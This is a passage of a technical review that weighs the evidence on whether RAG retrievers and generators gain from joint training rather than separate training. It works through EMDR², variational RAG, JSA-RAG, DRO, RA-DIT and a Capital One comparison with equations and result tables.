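REALM and RAG also assume that the generator reads one passage at a time. If it reads 50 together, the sum has to cover every possible set of 50 passages, which is hopeless to compute even approximately by listing them. Sachan, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Training of Multi-Document Reader and Retriever*, avoided this with a method called EMDR², which Atlas later tried as one of its four losses. It maximises

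$$\log P(y \mid x, d_1, \dots, d_K) + \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{sg}\big[P(y \mid x, d_k)\big]\, P(d_k \mid x).$$

The first term trains the generator, a T5 model with Fusion-in-Decoder, on all $K$ passages at once, as it will read them in use. The second term trains the retriever and has the same form as the RAG objective, with the generator scoring each passage alone. The symbol sg means that training treats the generator's likelihood as a constant, so the generator does not learn to answer from single passages. This also saves memory and time.

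Splitting the set into single passages assumes that each passage contributes to the answer independently of the others. EMDR² still gives no credit to passages outside the top k. It reduces that problem by using a large k of 50, refreshing its index every 500 steps, and pretraining for a long time. The retriever first trained for 100,000 steps on matching sentences to their source passages. Both models then trained for 82,000 steps with the EMDR² objective on sentences with hidden names.

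Sachan and colleagues compared joint training with several frozen retrievers, using a generator of the same size and 50 passages each time. These are exact-match percentages on the test questions:

| Retriever | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained on hidden names, then frozen | 40.1 | 59.8 | 40.2 |
| DPR, then frozen | 48.3 | 66.3 | 45.2 |
| Pre-trained on hidden names, tuned like DPR, then frozen | 50.4 | 68.8 | 46.8 |
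| EMDR² | 52.5 | 71.4 | 48.7 |

On Natural Questions, EMDR² beats the retriever that never trained on questions by 12.4 points, but beats the best separately tuned retriever by only 2.1. Ordinary contrastive training could therefore have produced most of the 12.4-point gain. The advantage of about two points over separate tuning holds on all three datasets, and EMDR² achieves it without labelled passages.

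A closer comparison starts both systems from the same DPR retriever and an ordinary T5 generator. On the development questions, training the retriever jointly with the generator instead of freezing it raised exact match from 47.3% to 50.0% on Natural Questions, from 65.5% to 70.5% on TriviaQA and from 46.0% to 49.0% on WebQuestions. This is some of the best early evidence that joint training can help even when the retriever has already been trained on relevance labels.

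EMDR²'s results don't establish that the retriever and generator have to train at the same time. FiD-KD, an earlier method, trains the generator, then trains the retriever to match the generator's attention, and repeats both steps. It scored 49.6% on Natural Questions and 68.8% on TriviaQA, between two and three points below EMDR². But Sachan and colleagues took those figures from the FiD-KD paper, and EMDR² was pre-trained differently, so the training schedule may not explain the gap.

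The retriever's starting point made little difference to the final results. Before joint training, the share of Natural Questions with an answer in the top 50 passages ranged from 66.4% to 84.5%, depending on the initial retriever. Afterwards it was 86.3% in every case, and exact match differed by at most half a point. The generator's starting point mattered more when training data were scarce. On WebQuestions, the smallest dataset, a generator pre-trained to predict hidden names scored 49.9%, compared with 47.7% for a plain T5.

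The choice of objective had less predictable effects. Sachan and colleagues tried a loss that, like Atlas's perplexity distillation, leaves the retriever's current probabilities out of the posterior. It scored 49.9% on Natural Questions and 69.6% on TriviaQA, close to EMDR²'s 50.4% and 71.1%. But on WebQuestions, training diverged and the score fell to 28.8%, below the frozen retriever's 46.0%. In the Atlas experiments, perplexity distillation was more stable than EMDR², so stability probably depends as much on the models and data as on the objective.

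### Variational RAG: a retriever that sees the answer

A more direct way to find passage D is to search with both the question and the answer, as Paranjape and colleagues' second retriever does during training. Mishra, Madan and colleagues developed the same idea at about the same time in *Variational Learning for Unsupervised Knowledge Grounded Dialogs* (2021). Later work calls both methods variational RAG.

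Let $Q(d \mid x, y)$ be the probability that the second retriever gives to passage $d$. Variational RAG maximises

$$\sum_d Q(d \mid x, y) \log P(y \mid x, d) \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(Q(d \mid x, y)\,\|\,P(d \mid x)\big).$$

The first term trains the generator on passages retrieved using the answer. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, brings the two retrievers' distributions closer, so the ordinary retriever learns to find from the question alone the passages that the other finds when it is also given the answer. The whole expression is a lower bound on the original objective, $\log P(y \mid x)$, and equals it only when $Q$ matches the true posterior over passages.

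A retriever finds the right passage much more often when it can see the answer. On the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, Paranjape and colleagues found that the second retriever placed the passage the speaker had used in its top 10 for 88.4% of turns. On MS MARCO questions, the figure was 86.2%. For a retriever trained on the RAG objective, it was only slightly more than half on both datasets.

This second retriever should search the whole collection. Mishra and colleagues also tested a version that chooses only among a few passages that DPR picked before training began. On OR-QuAC, their conversational question set, the resulting retriever had the labelled passage in its top five for only 38.6% of turns, compared with 49.0% for DPR without further training and 56.9% for full variational RAG. When the right passage is missing from the initial list, training can only reward wrong ones, which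 can make the retriever worse.

Unlike many papers on joint training, this one includes a frozen-retriever baseline, which pairs DPR with a GPT-2 generator fine-tuned on the same conversations. BLEU-4 scores each reply by the sequences of up to four words it shares with the recorded reply.

| Dataset and measure | Frozen DPR | Top-k RAG | Variational RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-QuAC, recall at 5 | 49.0 | 54.9 | 56.9 |
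| OR-QuAC, BLEU-4 | 7.97 | 7.64 | 9.11 |
| DSTC9, recall at 5 | 34.3 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
| DSTC9, BLEU-4 | 7.17 | 8.27 | 8.67 |
| DoQA, recall at 5 | 71.7 | 79.0 | 79.1 |
| DoQA, BLEU-4 | 15.73 | 17.73 | 16.88 |

DSTC9 contains requests to a travel assistant, and DoQA contains questions about cooking. Both joint methods improved retrieval on every dataset, but better retrieval did not always produce better replies. On OR-QuAC, top-k RAG found more of the right passages than frozen DPR but scored slightly lower on BLEU-4.

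On DSTC9, the measure understates much of the improvement because a wrong reply can share most of its words with the correct one. For example, when a user asked whether a restaurant takes reservations, RAG replied that it does not, although it does. When Mishra and colleagues gave no credit for replies based on the wrong passage, the score was 2.60 with frozen DPR and 7.45 with RAG.

These figures come from joint training followed by a phase that trained only the generator. Without that phase, RAG's BLEU-4 on DoQA was 0.77, compared with 15.73 for the frozen baseline. Mishra and colleagues observe that the generator often lags behind the retriever. Their stopping rule probably made this worse, because it ended joint training when the retriever's recall stopped improving, even if the generator was still improving.

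The second retriever also creates a mismatch between training and use. The generator is trained on passages retrieved using the answer, but in use it receives the poorer passages that the ordinary retriever finds. Paranjape and colleagues address this by drawing some training passages from the ordinary retriever and increasing their share towards the end of training.

Computing the bound requires another approximation because $Q$ also covers the whole collection. Mishra and colleagues sum over the top passages from each retriever, which reduces the bias of the shortcut but does not remove it. *Variational Open-Domain Question Answering* (2022) instead samples from a longer list of top passages and corrects the result with importance weights. Each weight compares a passage's intended probability with how often the sampling method picks it, so passages drawn too often count for less.

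### JSA-RAG: proposals, and a test for accepting them

In *Joint Stochastic Approximation and Its Application to Learning Discrete Latent Variable Models*, Ou and Song (2020) raise two objections to variational training. First, it optimises a bound, and the gap between the bound and the real objective depends on how good $Q$ is. Second, the gradient for $Q$ is hard to estimate because changing $Q$ changes which items are sampled during training. The usual estimators are either biased or have high variance.

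JSA-RAG instead uses joint stochastic approximation (JSA), which draws examples from the true posterior and trains $Q$ to predict them. This reverses the direction of the divergence and turns the update for $Q$ into ordinary supervised learning, which needs no gradient through the sampling step.

Cao and colleagues applied this to retrieval in JSA-RAG. The second retriever proposes a passage $d$, and the system computes an importance weight from all three models:

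$$w(d) = \frac{P(d \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, d)}{Q(d \mid x, y)}.$$

If the passage currently held is $d_{\text{old}}$, the system accepts the proposal with probability

$$\min\!\left(1, \frac{w(d)}{w(d_{\text{old}})}\right).$$

If it rejects the proposal, it keeps the old passage and counts it again.

In the four-passage example, suppose the second retriever proposes D 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. The weight for B is 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.2 = 0.3, and the weight for D is 0.05 × 0.9 / 0.4 = 0.1125. If the system holds D and the retriever proposes B, the system always accepts B. If it holds B and the retriever proposes D, it accepts D with probability 0.1125 / 0.3 = 0.375. Over many steps, the system holds D 26.5% of the time, which is D's posterior, even though the retriever proposes D 40% of the time.

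The held passages then serve as labels. After 50 steps, both retrievers learn to give them a higher probability, and the generator learns to produce the answer from them. On average, the gradient for D's score is 0.265 − 0.05 = +0.215, the same as under the full sum. JSA-RAG therefore keeps the retriever's original training goal and is meant to estimate the original gradient without the bias of the top-k shortcut.

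In practice some of that bias remains. Cao and colleagues calculate all probabilities over the union of the two retrievers' top-10 lists, so a passage that neither retriever lists still gets no credit. With at most 20 candidates, the system could also avoid sampling noise by running the generator once with each and computing the posterior exactly. The paper doesn't include this version, and comparing against it would show how much the accept-or-reject step contributes beyond the better list of candidates.

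### How much the better estimate improved answers

Cao's team started with BGE-large, a 326-million-parameter retriever, as the question encoder. Their generator was Mistral-7B, which they tuned by training a small set of added weights. They kept the passage encoder frozen in these comparisons.

| Method | TriviaQA, exact match | Natural Questions, exact match | TriviaQA, recall at 1 | Natural Questions, recall at 1 |
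|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base retriever | Not tested | Not tested | 33.3 | 26.3 |
| Top-k RAG | 72.8 | 50.5 | 36.0 | 27.6 |
| Variational RAG | 72.3 | 49.0 | 36.8 | 27.0 |
| JSA-RAG | 75.2 | 51.1 | 37.4 | 29.2 |

JSA-RAG did best on every measure here, although its lead over top-k RAG on Natural Questions was only half a point. It also led on MS MARCO and on two conversational datasets. On OR-QuAC, its training steps took about a third longer than top-k RAG's.

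All three joint methods improved on the base retriever, most of all on MS MARCO, where JSA-RAG raised recall at 1 from 10.5% to 24.8%. Top-k RAG reached 23.2%, so most of that gain came from joint training rather than from JSA-RAG's better estimate. The recall figures for the three question sets depend on GPT-4o, which chose one correct passage per question from 100 candidates that BGE-large had found. Other passages may answer the question equally well but still count as misses.

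The main limitation is that the exact-match columns compare joint methods only with each other. They include no generator trained on the frozen base retriever's passages, so they can't show whether joint training improved the answers, or by how much. The earlier results on OR-QuAC are a reason not to assume that it did. Frozen DPR with GPT-2 scored 7.97 on BLEU-4 in Mishra and colleagues' experiments, while JSA-RAG with the same kinds of model scored 7.76 in Cao and colleagues'. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, since DPR's own recall at 1 was 19.8% in one study and 31.2% in the other.

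On TriviaQA, variational RAG retrieved better than top-k RAG but answered slightly worse. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the retriever and generator improving out of sync. Another experiment supports this explanation. They froze each trained retriever and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps, this time with the top 10 passages in one prompt. Exact match on TriviaQA rose to 74.8% for top-k RAG, 75.5% for variational RAG and 76.1% for JSA-RAG. On Natural Questions the figures were 51.1%, 52.0% and 52.4%.

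Variational RAG now beats top-k RAG on both datasets, so its weakness was probably in the generator, which had been trained on passages retrieved using the answer. JSA-RAG's lead over variational RAG also shrinks, from 3.0 points to 0.6 on TriviaQA and from 2.0 to 0.4 on Natural Questions. Training the generator separately at the end therefore provides much of the same gain as the accept-or-reject step.

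Cao and colleagues also checked whether the estimates had lower variance. The second retriever's gradient stayed fairly steady in size during the first 4,000 steps of JSA-RAG but often spiked in variational RAG. Training improved this retriever only modestly. On OR-QuAC, an untrained DPR model that saw the answer ranked the labelled passage first for 44.3% of turns. This rose to 45.7% with variational RAG and 46.9% with JSA-RAG. Most of the second retriever's advantage over the ordinary one came from adding the answer to the query.

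Updating the passage encoder had a larger effect than changing the estimator. On OR-QuAC, when the index was rebuilt every 100 steps, JSA-RAG's BLEU-4 rose from 7.76 to 10.26 and its recall at 1 rose from 40.4% to 49.4%. Top-k RAG's BLEU-4 also rose, from 6.57 to 8.50, which is higher than JSA-RAG's score with a frozen passage encoder. Rebuilding the index this often is impractical for a collection the size of Wikipedia, so developers with large collections may have to settle for the smaller gains from a better estimator.

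Atlas found no systematic difference between retriever losses, which Cao and colleagues cite as a reason to develop a more principled method. That result could equally mean that the choice of estimator matters less than which parts of the system are trained and on which passages. Cao and colleagues' results with the rebuilt index and the retrained generator fit this second reading quite well.

### DRO: learning from lists of passages

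EMDR², variational RAG and JSA-RAG all train the retriever on how well the generator answers from one passage at a time, so they can undervalue passages that are useful only in combination.

In *Direct Retrieval-augmented Optimization* (2026; preprint 2025), Shi, Yan and colleagues drop the independence assumption. Their method, DRO, scores whole lists of passages. A retriever called ColBERTv2 finds 20 passages. A language model, the selector, reads the question with all 20 and writes the identifiers of five passages in order. The generator answers from those five.

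DRO keeps its retriever, ColBERTv2, frozen and trains a selector placed after it. This avoids index refreshes, but training cannot recover a passage that ColBERTv2 leaves out of the top 20.

There are 1,860,480 ordered lists of five passages from 20, so DRO samples. In each round, the selector draws eight lists $z$ per question, and the generator computes the likelihood of the right answer with each. Dividing by the sum of the eight likelihoods gives the weights $w(z)$. Both models then train on the same lists by minimising

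$$L_S = -\sum_z w(z) \log P(z \mid x), \qquad L_G = -\sum_z w(z) \log P(y \mid x, z).$$

The selector thus learns to produce the lists that led to good answers, and the generator learns mostly from those lists. DRO then samples new lists with the updated selector and repeats the process.

Shi and colleagues point out that this resembles reinforcement learning, with the likelihood of the right answer as the reward. In a separate paper, He and colleagues criticise reinforcement learning for RAG because repeated sampling makes it slow and unstable. In DRO, sampling more lists per question reduced the variance. Performance peaked after two rounds with 14 lists per question, but took up to four rounds to peak with one list. Three or four lists were a reasonable compromise.

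The selector draws lists without using the answer, which brings back part of the original problem. If none of the eight lists contains the passages needed, no weight goes to a useful list. The weights still add up to 1, so the generator is trained to produce the answer from passages that don't support it.

Shi and colleagues give a proof that each round maintains or improves the likelihood of the right answer. The proof requires exact averages over all lists, but eight samples give only an approximation. Normalising the weights over so few samples also introduces some bias, though the paper describes the estimate as unbiased. In practice, scores still improved, mostly in the first three rounds, and barely changed after the fifth.

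One experiment casts doubt on the value of ordered lists. Shuffling the five chosen passages before the generator read them changed exact match from 42.4% to 42.3% on Natural Questions and from 40.4% to 40.5% on HotpotQA. The generator's accuracy apparently depends on which passages it gets but not on their order. Scoring unordered sets would reduce the number of possibilities from nearly two million to 15,504.

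With Llama-3-8B as both selector and generator, DRO reached 45.8% exact match on Natural Questions and 42.2% on HotpotQA. DDR-RAG, a joint method that ranks passages individually, scored 40.7% and 31.7%. DRO's lead was larger on HotpotQA, whose questions usually need two passages, as expected if scoring lists helps.

Some of the baseline figures may be unreliable, though. DDR-RAG's reported F1 on Natural Questions is 28.8%, lower than its reported exact match. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words, so it can't be lower than exact match on the same answers. At least one of the two figures must be wrong or come from a different test. Atlas scores 26.7% on Natural Questions in the same table, well below what it reached after training on only 64 examples. Shi and colleagues copied some baseline results from other papers and present those only for reference.

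Their experiments with one model frozen are more informative. These are F1 scores after five rounds, with Mistral-7B as the starting point for both models:

| Dataset | Only generator trained | Only selector trained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| HotpotQA | 44.6 | 43.1 | 47.9 |
| MuSiQue | 22.6 | 21.8 | 25.3 |
| 2WikiQA | 40.1 | 39.0 | 43.7 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 16.5 | 15.7 | 18.3 |

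Training the selector as well as the generator added between 1.8 and 4.2 points. The gain was largest on Natural Questions and smaller on the three sets of multi-step questions, even though passages should depend on each other most in those sets. This suggests that much of the selector's benefit comes from choosing individually useful passages, which doesn't require scoring lists.

The table shows that training both models beats training only one, but this doesn't establish Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the two have to train together. They had trained a selector with a frozen generator and a generator with a frozen selector. Combining those two without further training would have tested whether the models needed to adapt to each other.

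## RA-DIT and the Capital One comparison: training the two parts separately

*RA-DIT* (Lin, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2023) describes a large system whose retriever and generator were trained in separate runs, a combination missing from the DRO experiments. It doesn't compare the system with a jointly trained version. Lawton and colleagues at Capital One published a direct comparison of joint and separate training in November 2025, and it is the strongest evidence so far that joint training has little benefit over training the two parts separately.

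### How RA-DIT tunes the two models

RA-DIT starts from Llama 65B, a language model with 65 billion parameters, and Dragon+, a dense retriever that has already had extensive contrastive training. It retrieves from a collection of 399 million passages, 37 million from Wikipedia and the rest from web pages.

The generator trains on 20 datasets of conversations, questions, summaries and reasoning problems. For most examples, Dragon+ retrieves several passages, and each passage becomes a separate training example with the same right answer. In a conference talk, Lin and colleagues illustrated this with a user whose graphics card keeps failing with the error "Xid 79". One retrieved passage is about a damaged chip causing the failure, and another is about Microsoft leaving the hardware market. The generator is trained to give the same advice about power adapters with either passage in its prompt.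 It thus learns to use helpful text and to rely on what it learned in earlier training when the text is useless.

The retriever trains in its own run, with the original Llama frozen. For each retrieved passage $d_k$, Llama computes the likelihood of the right answer, and a temperature $\tau$ turns these likelihoods into a target distribution:

$$t_k = \frac{e^{P(y \mid x, d_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{P(y \mid x, d_j)/\tau}}.$$

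With likelihoods of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 gives targets of 0.27, 0.44 and 0.29, while a temperature of 0.1 gives the second passage 98% of the total. If $r_k$ is the retrieval probability, the loss is

$$L = \sum_k r_k \log \frac{r_k}{t_k}.$$

This is close to Atlas's perplexity distillation, but with the two distributions swapped. The gradient for a passage's score becomes $r_k\,(\log (r_k/t_k) - L)$, which has the passage's current retrieval probability, $r_k$, as a factor. The score of a useful passage with a probability of 0.01 therefore rises only slightly, as it does under the RAG objective, whereas Atlas's version would raise it sharply.

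Both runs start from the untuned models. The retriever therefore learns which passages suit the original Llama, but the finished system pairs it with the tuned Llama. If the two models needed to adapt to each other, this mismatch should reduce performance somewhat.

### Gains that add up without joint training

To separate the effects of the two steps, Lin and colleagues tested every combination of tuned and untuned models on ten tasks, with five solved examples in the prompt. The table shows the average reported in *RA-DIT* and the results for three of the tasks. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

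| Version | Ten-task average | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tuned | 53.8 | 41.7 | 73.0 | 61.7 |
| Retriever only | 54.4 | 42.2 | 74.9 | 63.0 |
| Generator only | 53.9 | 42.8 | 73.1 | 64.8 |
| Both, separately | 54.6 | 43.8 | 75.0 | 64.3 |

Tuning the retriever added 0.6 points on average, tuning the generator added 0.1, and combining the two added 0.8. The combined gain is at least as large as the sum of the separate gains, so the mismatch between the retriever and the tuned generator caused no visible loss.

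Lin and colleagues also tested whether the two models benefit from adapting to each other. In preliminary experiments, they trained the retriever on feedback from the tuned generator, or the generator on passages from the tuned retriever, for one or two rounds, and saw no further gains. They give no figures for these rounds, but the result is evidence against the idea that each model keeps improving as the other changes.

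The total gain of 0.8 points is too small to show much about how the two steps interact, and the five examples in the prompt probably hid some of the benefit of tuning the generator. On six of the tasks, with ten passages from the untuned retriever and no examples, the original Llama averaged 44.3. Ordinary instruction tuning on the same datasets raised this to 47.8, and tuning with retrieved passages raised it to 51.0. With five examples, the scores were 56.6, 55.6 and 55.8, in the same order. The examples already show the model what kind of answer to give, so it gains less from tuning. Lin and colleagues did not publish the four-way comparison without examples, where any mismatch between the separately tuned retriever and generator would have been easier to see.

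The separately tuned RA-DIT also beat Atlas, averaging 60.9 against 56.8 on eight tasks after training on 64 examples of each. This is weak evidence about training strategy, because RA-DIT has a newer retriever and a generator with about six times as many parameters. Most of the lead came from two tasks, matching names in news text to Wikipedia entries (80.5 against 66.5) and filling in missing facts about named things (72.8 against 58.9). The systems were one point apart on Natural Questions, and Atlas was ahead on TriviaQA.

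In RA-DIT, training both of Dragon+'s encoders on unlabelled text lowered the average score on six tasks from the untuned retriever's 56.6 to 54.0, while training only the query encoder left it at 56.6. Siriwardhana and colleagues and Cao and colleagues had earlier seen large gains from updating the passage encoder, but both had applied DPR to material unlike its training data. Dragon+ had much broader training than DPR, and a short run on generator feedback may have undone some of it.

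### The Capital One experiment

Lawton and colleagues built four systems by pairing each of two small retrievers, MiniLM and MPNet, with each of two generators, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Each system retrieves five passages for each question from a collection of 29.9 million Wikipedia passages. They trained and tested the systems on HotpotQA and PopQA, going through the training data once.

Separate training tunes the retriever on labelled passages with a contrastive loss much like DPR's. It tunes the generator to produce the right answers from passages found by the untuned retriever. Joint training uses the original RAG objectives, RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token, and no passage labels. Two-phase training uses the RAG-Token objective to tune first the generator and then the retriever. All the strategies keep the passage vectors frozen, so tuning the retriever changes only how it encodes questions.

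These are averages over the four systems. The hours are for one training run on a machine with eight GPUs.

| Strategy | HotpotQA, exact match | HotpotQA, recall at 5 | HotpotQA, hours | PopQA, exact match | PopQA, recall at 5 | PopQA, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 10.3 | 19.1 | 0 | 12.6 | 17.4 | 0 |
| Retriever only, from labels | 11.1 | 21.4 | 3.5 | 18.2 | 30.8 | 0.4 |
| Generator only | 28.4 | 19.1 | 23.8 | 32.1 | 17.4 | 2.9 |
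| Separate | 29.3 | 21.4 | 27.4 | 40.6 | 30.8 | 3.2 |
| Two-phase | 30.0 | 25.1 | 61.0 | 41.0 | 33.3 | 9.4 |
| Joint, RAG-Sequence | 29.1 | 24.0 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 32.8 | 7.9 |
| Joint, RAG-Token | 29.5 | 24.3 | 49.3 | 41.6 | 33.1 | 8.0 |

Against a tuned generator with a frozen retriever, joint training with RAG-Token gains 1.1 points on HotpotQA and 9.5 on PopQA. Separate training makes it possible to split each of these gains into the part that comes from tuning the retriever at all and the part that comes from tuning it jointly:

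$$\begin{aligned}
\text{HotpotQA:}\quad 29.5 - 28.4 &= (29.3 - 28.4) + (29.5 - 29.3) = 0.9 + 0.2,\\
\text{PopQA:}\quad 41.6 - 32.1 &= (40.6 - 32.1) + (41.6 - 40.6) = 8.5 + 1.0.
\end{aligned}$$

Ordinary training on labelled passages would thus account for about four-fifths of the gain on HotpotQA and nine-tenths of the gain on PopQA. Without the separate-training arm, a reader would naturally have credited all 9.5 points on PopQA to joint training.

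Even the remaining 0.2 and 1.0 points are uncertain, because the paper gives no error bars and the results are inconsistent across the individual systems. The table below shows RAG-Token's exact match score minus that of separate training.

| System | HotpotQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM and Llama-3-8B | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| MiniLM and Mistral-7B | −1.1 | +2.4 |
| MPNet and Llama-3-8B | +1.2 | −0.6 |
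| MPNet and Mistral-7B | +1.1 | +1.4 |

Joint training scores higher in five of the eight comparisons. The differences average 0.6 points with a standard error of about 0.4, which understates the uncertainty because the systems share models and questions. The results are consistent with a true advantage of zero or of about 1.5 points. Joint training beat the frozen retriever by at least 7 points in all four PopQA systems. On HotpotQA, its advantage over the frozen retriever was about 2 points with MPNet and close to zero with MiniLM.

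Two-phase training is the better test of whether the models need to train at the same time, because it uses the same answers and the same objective as joint training. It scored half a point above RAG-Token on HotpotQA and 0.6 below on PopQA, so updating both models in the same run brought no consistent benefit. However, the retriever in two-phase training still learns from a tuned generator's feedback, and the comparison does not test whether tuning the generator first helps the retriever. Another experiment with RA-DIT's design, in which the retriever learns from the untuned generator's feedback, would have tested this.

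On PopQA, tuning the retriever alone raised exact match by 5.6 points and tuning the generator alone raised it by 19.5, but combining the two separately tuned models raised it by 28.0, nearly 3 more than the sum. The extra gain is probably an effect of the scoring, although it resembles the mutual benefit that joint training is supposed to create. An untuned generator that finds the answer but writes it in a full sentence fails exact match, so giving it a better passage doesn't raise its score. F1, which is more lenient, rose by 8.0 points with the tuned retriever, 16.1 with the tuned generator and 24.6 with both, only 0.5 more than the sum.

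### Higher recall, but similar answers

The jointly trained retrievers found more of the labelled passages than the retrievers trained on the labels, which is surprising because joint training never used the labels. With RAG-Token, recall at 5 on HotpotQA was 24.3% for the jointly trained retriever and 21.4% for the one trained on labels. On PopQA, the figures were 33.1% and 30.8%.

The negatives are a likely explanation. The separate runs used batches of eight questions, so the retriever had to distinguish each labelled passage from only seven others, nearly all from unrelated questions. The RAG objective compares passages that the retriever itself ranked highly for the same question, which are much harder to tell apart. Karpukhin and colleagues found that larger batches and hard negatives both improved DPR. Lawton and colleagues acknowledge that a much larger batch might improve their separately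 tuned retriever. A known caching technique would allow a larger batch without more GPU memory.

The extra recall barely improved the answers. On HotpotQA, training on labels raised recall by 2.3 points and exact match by 0.9, while replacing that retriever with the jointly trained one raised recall by another 2.9 points but exact match by only 0.2. If joint training taught the retriever which passages help the generator, beyond which are relevant, one would expect answers to improve more than recall. In this experiment, joint training looks mainly like a way to learn relevance without labels.

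HotpotQA may exaggerate the effect, because finding one of two required paragraphs raises recall but often leaves the question unanswerable. On PopQA, where questions need only one fact, the extra recall was somewhat more useful, with a 2.3-point gain raising exact match by about 1 point.

### Which way the set-up leans

Some of the experiment's limits put separate training at a disadvantage, while others hurt joint training. The clearest disadvantage for separate training was the small batch. With a stronger contrastive run, separate training might have closed the gap in recall and perhaps scored higher on exact match.

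The choice of learning rates, which set how far each training step changes a model, put joint training at a disadvantage. Lawton and colleagues tried nine values, from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$, for each model under separate and two-phase training. Trying every pair of values for joint training would have taken 81 runs per system, so they reused the rates from two-phase training. Those rates suit a retriever that learns from an already tuned generator. In joint training the generator starts untuned, so the best rates may differ. On HotpotQA, every joint run used a retriever rate of $3 \times 10^{-8}$, the second-lowest value tried.

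Lawton and colleagues also report scores on the same validation questions they used to choose the rates. Picking the best of nine runs tends to inflate a score slightly, and joint training did not get this advantage because its rates were already fixed.

The frozen passage vectors limit both sides of the comparison, and it is hard to guess which would gain more from updating them. EMDR²'s lead of about 2 points over separate tuning was clearer than any lead in the Capital One averages. Its index refreshes or its long joint pre-training may explain that difference.

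### Hours, labels and learning-rate searches

Separate training is much cheaper. On HotpotQA it took 27.4 hours, compared with 49.3 for RAG-Token and 61.0 for two-phase training. On PopQA, RAG-Token took two and a half times as long as separate training. (The paper's appendix lists only 35 to 39 hours for two-phase training on HotpotQA, but those figures appear to omit the generator phase, since adding its 23.8 hours gives the 61.0 in the main results.)

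Training the retriever on labels took 3.5 hours, because the retriever is small and the generator does not run. Training it on generator feedback, in the second phase of two-phase training, took about 37 hours. Only the retriever changes in that phase, but a generator of 7 or 8 billion parameters has to process every retrieved passage. Joint training saves some of this time by using each pass through the generator to update both models.

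Searching for good learning rates changes the comparison further. If every run takes the average time, trying nine learning rates for each model on HotpotQA takes about 250 hours with separate training and 550 with two-phase training. Trying all 81 pairs of rates in joint training with RAG-Token would take about 4,000 hours. Lawton and colleagues therefore recommend separate training whenever passage labels are available. Without labels, they recommend joint training if suitable learning rates are already known and two-phase training if they are not.

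The main practical argument for the methods that take more compute is that they don't need labels showing which passage answers which question. Companies rarely have such labels for their own documents, but they may already have pairs of questions and answers, for instance in support logs. Separate training is still possible without human labels, since DPR lost little accuracy when its labels came from BM25, and Siriwardhana and colleagues tuned DPR on generated questions. The Capital One study did not test either substitute. Its strategies scored so closely that losing even a point to poorer labels could change which one scores highest, though separate training would still take the least compute.

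### Evidence from other systems

Joint training can also fail badly where training the retriever and generator in sequence works. *Retrieval as Attention* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) adapted the original RAG system to BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, and scored the retriever by nDCG over its top five passages.

| Training on BioASQ | nDCG | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 1.3 |
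| Generator only | 13.0 | 27.5 |
| Query encoder and generator jointly | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| Retriever from labels, then generator | 27.1 | 27.8 |
| Retriever from labels, then query encoder and generator jointly | 23.2 | 26.2 |

Joint training made the retriever collapse until it returned no relevant passages. Starting from a retriever already trained on labels prevented the collapse, but joint training still made both the retriever and the answers worse. In the Capital One systems, which also froze the passage vectors, joint training improved retrieval. Their very low learning rates for the retriever may have prevented similar damage.

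This generator depended little on its passages. Its exact-match score was 25.7% with no relevant passages and 27.8% with a retriever whose own score had doubled. A test like this can detect a collapse, but it has little power to distinguish between good retrieval strategies.

Jiang and colleagues blame the method but defend joint training in general. Their system, ReAtt, uses one model to retrieve and answer, and trains it to retrieve the passages it attends to most when answering. It learns from unrelated passages as well as the top-ranked ones. Joint training on BioASQ raised ReAtt's nDCG from 70.1 to 75.4 and its exact match from 17.2% to 47.2%. But no version of ReAtt had its retrieval and answering tuned separately, so much of the 30-point rise in exact match could be what any generator gains from training on the target questions.

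On the specialised collections that Siriwardhana and colleagues studied, joint training had a larger lead over separate tuning, between 1 and 10 points of exact match. However, their separately tuned system was only partly separate, because its query encoder was later trained jointly with the generator. That joint stage raised the share of COVID-19 questions for which DPR had the answer in its top 20 passages from 20.0% to 30.9%, close to the fully joint system's 31.2%. On news questions, the share rose from 31.9% to 41.9%. Training on labels first and then on answers may therefore work better than either alone, but the Capital One study does not include this combination.

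No direct replication of the Capital One comparison seems to have appeared in 2026. The closest result, from *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem*, favours joint training. Its system, CoRAG, has a reranker and a Llama-3-8B generator, and trains both by reinforcement learning on PopQA, with a reward of 1 if the response contains the right answer. These are accuracies by the same criterion:

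| Version | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trained | 65.8 | 63.2 | 75.0 | 49.7 |
| Reranker trained alone | 66.2 | 62.7 | 75.6 | 49.4 |
| Generator trained alone | 66.5 | 63.4 | 76.3 | 51.5 |
| Both trained jointly | 71.3 | 72.5 | 81.0 | 58.3 |
| Joint generator, original reranker | 70.1 | 69.8 | 80.8 | 56.1 |
| Joint reranker, original generator | 66.3 | 62.5 | 75.0 | 50.0 |

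The table has no row for a separately trained reranker combined with a separately trained generator. If their gains added up, as they did in RA-DIT, the combination would score about 67% on PopQA, roughly 4 points below the 71.3% from joint training. That would be a much larger advantage for joint training than Lawton and colleagues found.

Nearly all of the gain from joint training is in the generator. With the original reranker, the jointly trained generator keeps 4.3 of the 5.4 points gained on PopQA, while the jointly trained reranker adds almost nothing to the original generator. It is unclear why a generator trained alone, with the same algorithm and questions, gained only 0.7 points.

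One possible explanation is that joint training shows the generator more varied text. The generator gets a single passage per question during training. A frozen reranker always selects the same passage, but one that is still learning keeps selecting new ones, so the generator would learn to cope with worse passages. If this is the reason, a developer could get much the same effect by training the generator alone on a random choice from the top-ranked passages. The jointly trained generator may also simply have had more training or better settings. Repeating the experiment with varied passages and an equal amount of training would separate these explanations.

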